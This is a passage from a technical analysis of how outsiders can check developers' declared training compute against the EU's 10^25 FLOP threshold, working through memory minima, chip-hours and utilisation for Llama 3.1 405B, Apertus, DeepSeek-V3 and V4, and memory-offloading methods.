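The model states used only a modest part of each chip's memory. Each chip held the weights for about 3.2 billion parameters, plus a share of the optimizer values, which were split across the copies of the model. With 8,192 chips, the model states come to roughly 20 GB per chip, including 32-bit gradients. With 16,384 chips, the gradients were also split across the copies, and the model states come to about 7 GB per chip plus gradients in transit. The rest of the memory was left for activations and buffers.

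Memory limits affected the model's design. Meta had planned 128 layers, but the chips at the start of the pipeline also had to hold the token table and were running short of memory. The engineers removed one layer from the first group of chips and, to even out the work, one from the last. In a test on a smaller version, this balancing lowered peak memory by 5 GB and let them switch off recomputation, which made training 17.5 per cent faster.

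### Why the ratio does not depend on model size

The gap between 81 and 16,384 follows from the two formulas. To finish a run in L seconds, a developer needs 6PD / (L × H × U) chips. To hold the model states, it needs 16P / M. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the ratio R:

R = 6DM / (16HUL)

P appears in both expressions and cancels. A larger model needs proportionally more memory and arithmetic, so for a fixed number of tokens its size doesn't affect the ratio. The ratio depends on the number of tokens, the time allowed, the utilisation, and a chip's memory relative to its speed.

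Training on 15.6 trillion tokens in 90 days, using H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, gives an R of 152, or about 12,300 chips. Meta's peak of 16,384 chips is higher because the company wanted to finish sooner. At the same utilisation and without interruptions, the full cluster would need 68 days. The table varies one condition at a time and includes BLOOM for comparison.

| Run | Chips for memory | Chips to finish on time | Ratio |
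|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM: 366 billion tokens, A100s, 117 days, 32% utilisation | 36 | 384 | 11 |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens, H100s, 90 days, 40% | 81 | 12,300 | 152 |
| The same with 70 billion parameters | 14 | 2,130 | 152 |
| 405 billion parameters with 8.1 trillion tokens | 81 | 6,400 | 79 |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens, on 80 GB A100s | 81 | 39,100 | 482 |

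Llama's ratio is so much higher than BLOOM's mainly because Meta used 43 times as many tokens. Faster chips lower the ratio. The H100 has the same 80 GB of memory as the larger A100 but more than three times the speed, so fewer chips can finish the job while the memory minimum stays the same.

The cancellation holds only if D does not depend on P. Under the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, used in the fourth row of the table, D grows with P, and so does the ratio. Meta trained on almost twice as many tokens as the rule suggests because it had estimated from its own experiments that a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens would be the best use of its compute.

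R is also the factor by which a lower bound based on memory understates compute. For the 90-day run, the bound is 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a fortieth of the EU's figure, although the model's actual training compute was almost four times that figure. The bound would be close to the actual compute only if the run had used about 100 billion tokens, fewer than BLOOM was trained on.

### The two estimates side by side

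Comparing the architecture-based and hardware-based estimates is a more promising test. In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) list agreement between the two as one possible way to verify a declaration.

Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours are 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At the H100's peak speed they could have yielded 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP. Dividing 6PD by this amount gives an implied utilisation of 34.5 per cent. The Llama Team report higher rates for all three of the configurations they describe:

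| Chips | Length of text sequence | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Model utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 tokens | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 tokens | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 tokens | 380 | 38% |

The implied rate is 9 per cent below the lowest of these and 20 per cent below the highest. A checker who multiplied the chip-hours by the reported utilisation would therefore get between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 10 to 25 per cent more than Meta declared.

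At 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, 6PD takes 26.3 million chip-hours, which leaves about 4.5 million unexplained. An understated declaration would produce a discrepancy in this direction, but so would an accurate one if the chips spent some of their hours on anything other than the operations in 6PD.

### What could fill the gap

Interruptions are the obvious possible explanation. The Llama Team counted 466 in one 54-day period, of which 419 were unexpected. About 78 per cent of the unexpected ones had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. The chips work in step, so a single failure can force the whole job to restart. Meta still reports that useful training took up more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time. If that was true of those 54 days, each interruption lost less than 17 minutes of training on average. Over the whole run, a loss of just under 10 per cent would account for up to 3.1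 million chip-hours.

Idle time within a training step, however, has already lowered the 38 to 43 per cent utilisation, so counting it again would be a mistake. Chu and colleagues found that the time chips spent waiting for other parts of the pipeline was 5 to 12 per cent of the time they spent computing. Recomputation explained much of the discrepancy for BLOOM but matters little here, because Meta trained on the 8,192-token sequences without it.

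Attention work probably contributes. Nvidia's guide to benchmarking the same model includes attention in its count of operations per token, which comes to 9 per cent more than 6P. One of those nine points seems to be a slip, because Nvidia's calculation has 16 groups of attention keys and values where Meta's paper lists eight. The remaining 8 per cent is also too high, because it assumes that every token is compared with every other token in the sequence, but a language model compares each token only with earlier ones. When software skips the unnecessary half of the comparisons, attention adds about 4 per cent.

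This matters only if Meta's reported speeds include attention. The Llama Team do not state their formula, but the last row of the configuration table suggests that the speeds do include it. With sequences of 131,072 tokens, by Nvidia's method of counting, attention takes more operations than all the multiplications by parameters. If the reported 380 trillion FLOP/s left attention out, each chip would have been executing about 890 trillion, or 90 per cent of its peak. Counting only the necessary half of the attention operations still gives 64 per cent, far above the rate for short sequences. The inference is not certain, because Meta also stopped tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence, which would remove much of the attention work if most documents were short.

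If the speeds include attention by the generous count, 15.6 trillion tokens take 28.4 million chip-hours at 400 trillion FLOP/s. That is 92 per cent of the declared hours, which leaves 8 per cent for lost time and fits Meta's claim of more than 90 per cent useful time. Two ordinary causes, the attention count and lost time, are therefore enough to reconcile the declaration.

There are other possible causes. After the main stage, Meta trained the model on longer sequences for about 800 billion tokens. One passage of the paper places this stage after the 15.6 trillion tokens. If the 800 billion are additional, 6PD rises by 5 per cent to 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also branched off a separate model from the main run, trained it on another trillion tokens, mostly code, and used it to help collect training examples for the later stages. If that model also had 405 billion parameters, this extra training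 took 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6 per cent of the declared total.

Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant. Meta did six rounds of it, typically generating 10 to 30 answers per prompt and keeping the best. The model card defines its hours only as the "total GPU time required for training each model". Nvidia's hosted copy of the card adds that fine-tuning, annotation and evaluation ran on Meta's production infrastructure, but it is unclear whether the 30.84 million hours include them.

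| Possible use of the hours | Million chip-hours | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions and restarts | Up to 3.1 | Just under 10% of the declared hours |
| Attention in the main stage | 1.1 to 2.1 | 4 to 8% on top of 6PD |
| Long-sequence stage | 1.4 to 3.3 | 800 billion additional tokens, without attention or with all of it at full length |
| Separate model for code | 1.7 | 405 billion parameters, one trillion tokens |
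| Post-training | Not published | Included in the card's hours |

The items with numbers add up to about 10 million chip-hours at their upper ends, more than twice the gap, so some of them must be below their upper ends or fall outside the declared hours. With this many plausible explanations, a gap of 10 to 25 per cent gives no reason to suspect Meta of anything. It also means a developer could hide an extra trillion tokens in a gap of this size without an outsider noticing. A breakdown of the chip-hours by stage would narrow the possibilities considerably, and Meta must have had one to write the card.

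Meta evidently calculated the card's emissions figures from the chip-hours, since they come to about 0.29 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per chip-hour for each of the three models. Like BLOOM's energy figure, they therefore don't provide an independent check.

### When the utilisation is unknown

Meta published its utilisation, but many developers do not publish theirs, so a checker has to assume a value for them. If the chip-hours and peak speed are exact, the estimate is wrong by the same factor as the assumed utilisation.

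If the checker knows only that utilisation was between 20 and 60 per cent, the best single guess is the geometric mean, √(0.2 × 0.6) or about 35 per cent, because both ends of the range differ from it by the same factor, √3 or about 1.7. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical of large distributed runs. For that range, the geometric mean is about 39 per cent and the error falls to a factor of √(5/3), or about 1.3.

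| Assumed utilisation | Llama 3.1 405B, lowest estimate | Central estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 60% | 2.2 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| 30 to 50% | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 |

The wider range has the better central estimate only by luck. Both ranges contain the declared figure, but would also have contained many false ones. Given the published chip-hours, Meta could have declared anything from 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP without implying a utilisation outside Epoch AI's range.

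Epoch AI is more cautious in its own database. It marks an estimate as "Confident" if the true value has a 90 per cent chance of lying within a factor of three, and it includes in this category estimates that assume a utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent. The wider margin seems sensible because chip-hours and number formats are often uncertain too.

Utilisation remains uncertain even when the exact model and chip are known. Nvidia's benchmark trains the same architecture on 576 to 2,304 H100s and reports utilisation of 54 to 55 per cent, or about 50 per cent if attention is excluded to match 6PD. At this speed, Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens would have taken 21.4 million chip-hours instead of 30.84 million. But the benchmark uses at most a seventh as many chips as Meta did. It also runs for only 50 steps on artificial data and takes its timing from the final step, so it leaves out the failures and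 restarts of a run lasting months. A checker who used Nvidia's figure as a default would overestimate the compute of Llama 3.1 405B by more than 40 per cent.

Assuming the wrong number format can cause a larger error. Nvidia's benchmark on 2,304 chips processes 58 per cent more tokens per second when it uses 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic. Someone who assumed 16-bit training would calculate a utilisation of 79 per cent for that run and might mistake an honest declaration for a false one.

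Llama 3.1 405B would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if its utilisation had been under about 9 per cent, so no reasonable assumption about utilisation changes its classification. The assumption does matter for H100 runs of 5.6 to 9.4 million chip-hours, which fall below the threshold at 30 per cent utilisation and above it at 50 per cent.

Llama 3.1 70B, listed on the same model card, took 7.0 million chip-hours. Its hardware-based estimate runs from 0.75 to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, so it could fall on either side of the 10^25 line. The card gives the number of training tokens as "15T+", and with 15 trillion the architecture-based estimate is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, clearly below the line. That estimate and the reported chip-hours imply a utilisation of only 25 per cent. For the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters and 1.46 million chip-hours, the implied utilisation is 14 per cent.

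Neither falls within Epoch AI's typical range, although the developer, type of chip and model card are the same. This may partly be because attention makes up a larger share of the work in small models, adding about a quarter to 6P for the smallest. The plus sign in "15T+" may also stand for many more tokens, or the hours may include other work. A regulator who questioned every declaration with an implied utilisation below 30 per cent would question two of Meta's three.

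### Apertus: a token count that outsiders can repeat

Apertus 70B is the closest open counterpart to these models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS trained it on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 GPUs. It is a dense transformer, so the architecture-based estimate is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a sixth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, almost entirely because the model is a sixth of the size.

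Because the two models were trained on nearly the same number of tokens, the ratio of chips needed to finish training on time to chips needed to hold the model in memory should be nearly the same for both. For 80 GB H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the formula gives a ratio of 146 for Apertus and 152 for Llama. Apertus's cluster had 4,096 chips, which is 293 times the 14 H100s needed to hold its 70 billion parameters under the standard recipe. At 40 per cent utilisation, 4,096 H100s would finish the training in 45 days.

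The same arithmetic gives an expected range for the declared chip-hours. On chips as fast as the H100, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP should take 3.5 to 5.9 million chip-hours at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, or 36 to 60 days on all 4,096 chips. As with Llama, a figure somewhat above this range would have several innocent explanations, while one far below it would suggest faster chips, a smaller number format or a mistake.

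The memory minimum needs adjusting because the Apertus team replaced Adam with the AdEMAMix optimizer. Each 32-bit running average beyond Adam's two adds 280 GB for 70 billion parameters. With one more, the model states would take 20 bytes per parameter, or 1.4 TB, and the minimum would rise from 14 chips to 18. The team released the training code, so a checker can count the stored values instead of assuming Adam. The difference is trivial for a cluster of 4,096 chips, but it would matter if a developer claimed to have trained on 16.

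Apertus allows a better check on the token count. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that developers who release only weights often reveal little about their data beyond the number of tokens. They released the scripts that reconstruct the training data, along with intermediate versions of the model. An outsider can rebuild the data and count the tokens, which takes far less computing than training. The count would not prove that the team trained on the data exactly once. An auditor with enough chips could go further by repeating a short stretch of training between two intermediate versions and comparing the results. Nobody outside Meta can run either check on Llama 3.1 405B.

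## DeepSeek-V3: a disputed declaration for a mixture-of-experts model

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the weights of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 with a declaration about as detailed as Meta's. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and prominent people in the American AI industry began to question how much computing power the company had. V3 is also harder to check than BLOOM or Llama 3.1 405B because it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, so a checker has to know which parameter count belongs in which formula.

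### The declaration and the doubts

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion total parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. The report breaks down chip-hours by stage, which Meta did not do.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
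|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Most of the public argument was about the dollar figure, which is the chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price. DeepSeek said this figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments.

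Fortune (2025) reported that Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s. He said DeepSeek could not talk about them because US export controls prohibited it from having them. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview.

The heise online news report *DeepSeek* points out that Wang may have misunderstood an estimate by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which include H800s and H20s as well as H100s. According to heise online, SemiAnalysis counted 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 older A100s. DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and the two used them for trading and serving users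 as well as for training.

Patel and colleagues also object to treating the figure of about $6 million as the cost of V3. They estimate DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and point out that the published figure excludes research and the cost of owning the hardware. DeepSeek had already given largely the same caveat, but many people who repeated the figure omitted the caveat.

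Others doubted the declared training compute because V3 performed better than they expected from that amount. Epoch AI notes that Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute and still performs much worse. It attributes V3's advantage to better algorithms and finds under-reporting implausible. It considers the declared hours, if anything, high for a model of this design.

### Memory follows total parameters, compute follows active ones

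In each layer of a dense transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward block. DeepSeek-V3 uses a design called a mixture of experts, which replaces this block in 58 of the model's 61 layers with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One expert processes all tokens. A small component called the router scores the other 256 for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, so different tokens can go to different experts. The layer then combines the experts' outputs.

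The 248 experts that a token skips require no operations for that token, but they still need memory. For most of the run, one training step covered 62.9 million tokens, so an average expert processed about two million tokens per step. The chips had to calculate gradients for the experts and update them, so they had to hold the weights, gradients and optimizer values of all the experts throughout training.

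An outsider can derive both parameter counts from the released dimensions. The table takes the expert parameters from Epoch AI's calculation and most of the rest from the layer-by-layer count in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (Zhang and Su, 2025).

| Part of the model | Parameters, billions | Active per token, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 256 routed experts in each of 58 layers | 653.9 | 20.4 |
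| One shared expert in each of 58 layers | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Attention, 61 layers | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary feed-forward blocks, 3 layers | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token table and output layer | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Total | 671.0 | 37.6 |

The active total is slightly above the declared 37 billion. Without the token table, which involves no multiplications, it is 36.6 billion, so DeepSeek probably left the table out of its count.

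For a mixture-of-experts model, P is the total parameter count in the memory minimum but the active count in the compute formula. With DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, 6PD is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Mistakenly using the total of 671 billion makes the result 18 times larger, at 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is six times the threshold.

The declared chip-hours show that the lower count is right. Patel and colleagues note that the H800 has the same computing power as the H100, whose 16-bit peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, the pre-training hours could have yielded at most 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The higher count, 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, would require 628 per cent utilisation, or 314 per cent if all the arithmetic had used 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast.

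The formula with active parameters also assumes that every token reaches every expert selected for it. Some mixture-of-experts software drops tokens when too many go to the same expert, which reduces the number of operations. DeepSeek reports that it dropped none, because it continually adjusted the routers to even out the load.

V3 has 1.7 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but used less than a tenth of the training compute, so ranking the two models by the memory they need would put them in the wrong order for compute.

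The ratio of chips needed to finish on time to chips needed for memory also changes. The parameter count cancels out of this ratio for dense models but not for V3, whose ratio is 18 times lower than that of a dense model of the same total size. That dense model would have needed about 37,000 chips instead of 2,048 to train on the same tokens in the same time and at the same utilisation.

### A minimum of 110 to 118 chips

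DeepSeek departed from the standard recipe of 16 bytes per parameter. It kept the gradients and the master copy of the weights in 32-bit numbers, but stored Adam's two moments in 16-bit numbers and reports no visible loss of performance. Most of the multiplications used 8-bit numbers. The chips could have stored the weights for these multiplications in 8-bit form or converted them from 16-bit form when needed, so the table allows for both.

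| Model state | Bytes per parameter | 671 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights, 8-bit or 16-bit | 1 or 2 | 0.7 or 1.3 TB |
| Gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 2.7 TB |
| Master copy, 32-bit | 4 | 2.7 TB |
| Adam, first moment, 16-bit | 2 | 1.3 TB |
| Adam, second moment, 16-bit | 2 | 1.3 TB |
| Total | 13 or 14 | 8.7 or 9.4 TB |

An H800 has 80 GB of memory, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). The minimum number of chips is therefore 110 with 8-bit working weights and 118 with 16-bit ones. It would be 135 under the standard recipe. A checker who mistakenly used the active parameters would calculate a minimum of seven.

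Zhang and Su, who work at the Chinese AI company Baichuan, also arrive at 14 bytes per parameter. They add that fragmentation typically wastes 5 to 30 per cent of the allocated memory and that communication buffers take up another 0.8 to 2 GB per chip. If both come out of each chip's 80 GB, the minimum rises to between 125 and 174 chips before counting activations.

The published parameter count also leaves out an extra layer that V3 had during training. This layer predicted the token after next, and DeepSeek can remove it when the model is in use. If it has the same structure as most of the other layers, it adds about 11.6 billion parameters and raises the minimum number of chips by one or two. DeepSeek also kept a running average of all the weights to estimate the model's final performance early, but stored it in the host computers' ordinary memory rather than on the chips.

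The declared cluster had 17 to 19 times as many chips as it needed to hold the model states, so the declaration easily passes the memory test. The engineers used the extra chips to spread each layer's routed experts over 64 chips and the layers over 16 groups of chips, so a full set of experts occupied 1,024 chips. Their schedule for passing work between the groups required two copies of the parameters, but the second copy added little to the memory each chip needed because the experts were spread over so many chips.

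Neither the memory test nor the compute test can show whether the chips were H800s or the H100s that Wang alleged, because both have 80 GB of memory and the same peak speeds. The chips differ in their connections. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek's engineers, explains that the links between H800s in the same server carry 400 GB per second, compared with 900 for H100s. The engineers therefore avoided splitting individual layers by tensor parallelism and designed the router to send each token to experts on at most four servers.

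These choices make sense for a company with H800s, but they are only weak evidence that it used no other chips, since a model designed for slow links also runs on fast ones. Zhao and colleagues write that their network could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over two thousand.

### Testing the chip-hours

The necessary work is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the capacity at the 16-bit peak is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the implied utilisation is 35 per cent. Meta's declared hours for Llama 3.1 405B implied almost exactly the same rate, so on this test DeepSeek's declaration looks no more suspicious than Meta's.

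In 2025, Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek reported that training V3 on 2,048 chips achieved 38.9 per cent of the 16-bit peak, or 43.7 per cent if the count includes the unnecessary half of the attention comparisons. They measured this while comparing two network layouts and do not present it as an average over the whole run. The figure is also DeepSeek's own, but it is detailed enough for an outsider to test.

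Attention accounts for most of the difference between 35 and 39 per cent. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion FLOP per token, whereas six operations for each of 37 billion parameters come to 222 billion. The model's released dimensions give almost the same total as Zhao and colleagues, with 220 billion FLOP per token for the 36.6 billion parameters used in multiplications and 31 billion for the necessary attention comparisons in texts of 4,096 tokens. Attention therefore adds about 14 per cent to 6PD, compared with 4 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B.

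This total is too small to include the additional prediction layer. If that layer resembles the others, it adds about 10 billion FLOP per token, or 4 per cent of 6PD, mostly because it uses the large output layer a second time. DeepSeek's own count of operations therefore seems slightly too low for the training the company describes.

The training speed in tokens also matches the declaration. Zhao and colleagues report that a training step took 19.926 seconds and that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. The technical report gives a batch of 15,360 sequences with a maximum length of 4K tokens, or 62.9 million tokens at full length. Dividing this by the step time gives the same daily rate. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54.3 days and 2.667 million chip-hours, within about 0.1 per cent of the declared pre-training hours.

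The match is suspiciously good for a run of nearly two months, since it leaves almost no time for failures and restarts. DeepSeek probably calculated the hours instead of adding them up from a log. The technical report says each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and 14.8 times 180,000 is exactly 2,664,000.

DeepSeek reports that unstable training never forced it to return to an earlier checkpoint, but hardware failures could still have added chip-hours. If its cluster lost 10 per cent of the time to failures, the upper limit of what Meta reported, the run would have used about 0.3 million chip-hours more than the declared 2.788 million. A meter might therefore have recorded a higher total even if DeepSeek was honest about the run.

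The extension to longer texts provides another test, because attention accounts for much more of the computation there. DeepSeek trained for 1,000 steps on sequences of about 32,000 tokens and 1,000 on sequences of about 128,000. These 126 billion tokens were less than 1 per cent of the pre-training total, but they took 119,000 chip-hours, or 4.5 per cent as many as pre-training. The 6PD formula alone would give an implausible utilisation of 6.5 per cent for this stage. Including attention raises the compute estimate to about 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP and the utilisation to 25 per cent, which explains most of the high number of chip-hours per token.

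With attention and the longer texts included, V3's training compute is about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 16 per cent more than the 6PD estimate but still far below 10^25 FLOP.

All these figures come from DeepSeek, so their agreement is limited evidence. It would be hard to invent a step time, a batch size and an operation count that fit the released architecture so well, which suggests DeepSeek measured a real system. But a dishonest developer could measure real training steps and then understate how many there were.

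### Which peak speed to use

The utilisation figures above compare the run with the chip's 16-bit peak, although DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most multiplications. It kept attention, the output layer, the routers and some smaller operations in higher precision. Before the full run, it tested the method on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and their training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of that of 16-bit training.

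The format makes no difference to the architecture-based estimate, since the EU's rules count an operation the same at every precision. It does change the hardware-based estimate. The same training hours give very different utilisation figures:

| Operations counted | Peak speed, trillion FLOP/s | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 6PD | 989 (16-bit) | 35% |
| 6PD and necessary attention | 989 (16-bit) | 39% |
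| 6PD and all attention | 989 (16-bit) | 44% |
| 6PD | 1,500 (8-bit, Epoch AI's assumption) | 23% |
| 6PD | 1,979 (8-bit) | 17% |

Epoch AI calculated its figure of 23 per cent by assuming that DeepSeek had the slower version of the H800, which plugs into a standard expansion slot. Zhao and colleagues later wrote that the company uses the faster SXM version, and their percentages are consistent only with a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s.

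The run mixes 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so neither format's peak alone describes it. Comparing each part of the work with the peak for its own format gives a utilisation of about 22 per cent. This calculation treats the multiplications in the experts and those with most of the attention layers' weights as 8-bit, and the attention comparisons, routers and output layer as 16-bit.

Twenty-two per cent is low for a company that put so much effort into efficiency, but communication and waiting time help explain it. Each token has to travel to the chips that hold its eight experts and back in nearly every layer. Epoch AI calculates that if all this traffic went over the network between servers, sending the tokens to their experts on the forward pass would alone take 11 days of the 54-day run. The results also have to return, and the backward pass needs similar transfers. DeepSeek hid much of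 the delay by computing and communicating at the same time, but this took up 20 of each chip's 132 processing units. The chips also spent about a tenth of each step waiting for other groups in the pipeline.

A checker who knew only the chip-hours could easily choose the wrong peak. At 30 to 50 per cent of the 16-bit peak, the pre-training hours give 2.8 to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which includes the declared figure. At the same percentages of the 8-bit peak, they give 5.7 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The lower end is 1.7 times DeepSeek's 6PD, so an honest declaration would look understated.

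Low utilisation also makes it possible to hide work, because a more efficient developer could have trained on more tokens in the same hours. At 40 per cent of the 8-bit peak, roughly what Nvidia's 8-bit benchmark of Llama 3.1 405B achieved, the declared hours would be enough for 34 trillion tokens. To reach the EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP, the chips would have had to average 53 per cent of the 8-bit peak for the whole run. That is implausible for a mixture-of-experts model, so if the declared pre-training hours are true, pre-training almost certainly stayed below the EU's figure.

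### One run and a development programme

The declared chip-hours and token count may both be false. To reach 10^25 FLOP by the 6PD estimate, DeepSeek would have needed to train on about 45 trillion tokens, three times the declared number. At the declared speed, this would take 8.1 million chip-hours, or 165 days on 2,048 chips. If Patel and colleagues are right that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, it could have finished such a run in under three weeks by using all of them, assuming the same speed per chip.

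Their estimate therefore shows that DeepSeek could have carried out a larger run, but it is not evidence that one took place. Training V3 on 50,000 H100s for 54 days at the same utilisation would have required about 360 trillion tokens. Companies with many chips more often divide them among several projects than use them all for one run. The declared 2.788 million chip-hours are 0.6 per cent of what 50,000 chips provide in a year, so V3's declaration could be accurate even if the highest estimates of DeepSeek's hardware are right.

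Much of the remaining capacity presumably went into research. The larger model used to test 8-bit training was about the size of DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters. Training it on a trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the comparison required one run in each format, so the experiment used about 8 per cent as much compute as the final V3 run. For BLOOM, the final run produced 37 per cent of the project's computing emissions. If DeepSeek's split was similar, developing V3 took about 7.5 million chip-hours in total, but the company has not published the figure. Runs that DeepSeek abandoned would not appear in the released weights or in the final run's hours.

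V3's declaration also does not cover R1's training, although the public argument often confused the two models. Patel and colleagues note that the R1 paper does not mention compute, and they believe DeepSeek left it out because the figure would have shown that the company had more chips than it wanted to admit.

Epoch AI estimated R1's training compute from the published training method. In the first phase of reinforcement learning, the model wrote answers to problems and DeepSeek adjusted it to favour the successful ones. Epoch AI assumes about 8,000 steps, with 1,024 problems per step, 64 answers per problem and 4,000 tokens per answer. This gives about 2 trillion tokens and 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. The number of problems per step is a guess based on earlier DeepSeek work, and halving it would halve the estimate. If a second phase used as much compute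 as the first, V3 and R1 together would still total only about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training data can also include other models' output, which itself took compute to produce. DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to produce examples for V3's post-training, and the 5,000 declared hours probably don't include training that model. Patel and colleagues say that some of DeepSeek's data seems to come from OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek benefited from compute that OpenAI had paid for, but V3 still needed the same number of operations for each token it trained on. Comparing chips, memory and hours cannot show where the text came from.

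### DeepSeek-V4: tokens but no chip-hours

DeepSeek disclosed less about the hardware for its next generation of models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on preview versions of two mixture-of-experts models, still gives parameters and tokens:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | 6PD with active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
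| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

The introduction to the V3 report has the table of chip-hours and costs, but the introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* has no equivalent. Its pre-training chapter doesn't give the number of chips or the duration, and its list of contents doesn't include a section on compute clusters, as the V3 report's does. Without those figures, a checker can't calculate the implied utilisation. The memory calculation would also need new assumptions, because DeepSeek replaced Adam with the Muon optimizer for most of the parameters.

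This matters more for V4-Pro than it did for V3, because V4-Pro's 6PD is only 3 per cent below 10^25 FLOP. Correcting for rounding would not close the gap, since 6PD would still be 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP even if the true values were 49.5 billion active parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens.

But 6PD leaves out several kinds of work, any one of which could add the missing 3 per cent. V4-Pro has an additional prediction layer like the one that added about 4 per cent for V3. It also needs attention operations, though DeepSeek redesigned attention to make long texts cheaper to process, so V3's figure of 14 per cent does not apply. Unlike V3, the V4 models had sudden jumps in training error, and DeepSeek had to return to earlier checkpoints. If the 33 trillion tokens do not include those that the chips processed a second time, the total is higher. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist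 models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them.

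## MegaTrain and Kimi K2: training with less chip memory

The memory minimum, 16P/M, assumes that training takes 16 bytes per parameter and that all those bytes must be in the accelerators' own memory. The first assumption already failed for DeepSeek-V3, which took 13 to 14 bytes per parameter. Developers can avoid the second by offloading, which means storing part or all of the model states in each server's host memory, the ordinary memory of its central processor (CPU). Offloading lets a single chip train a model whose states would otherwise fill a dozen, but the training still takes the same number of operations.

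### Moving the model states off the chip

*ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) divides the work between the GPU and the CPU according to how much arithmetic each part needs. The forward and backward passes have to run on the GPU because their arithmetic grows with both the model and the batch. The optimizer's update takes a few operations per parameter whatever the batch size, so a CPU can usually keep up. ZeRO-Offload therefore keeps the 16-bit weights on the GPU and moves the gradients, the master copy of the weights and Adam's two moments to host memory, where the CPU applies the update.

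The GPU then needs 2 bytes per parameter for model states instead of 16. Ren and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on one V100, an older Nvidia chip. The model's weights take 26 GB, and its full model states take 208 GB. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, the minimum number of 80 GB chips needed to hold the model states falls from 14 to two.

*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also moves the weights out of GPU memory. Host memory holds all the model states, and the GPU receives the weights of one layer at a time. While the GPU computes that layer, the next layer's weights load into a second buffer. The GPU discards each layer's weights after use and saves activations only at regular intervals. In the backward pass, it starts from the nearest saved activations, reruns a few layers to recover the rest, and then works back through those layers.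 It sends each layer's gradients to host memory as soon as they are ready, and the CPU runs Adam on them.

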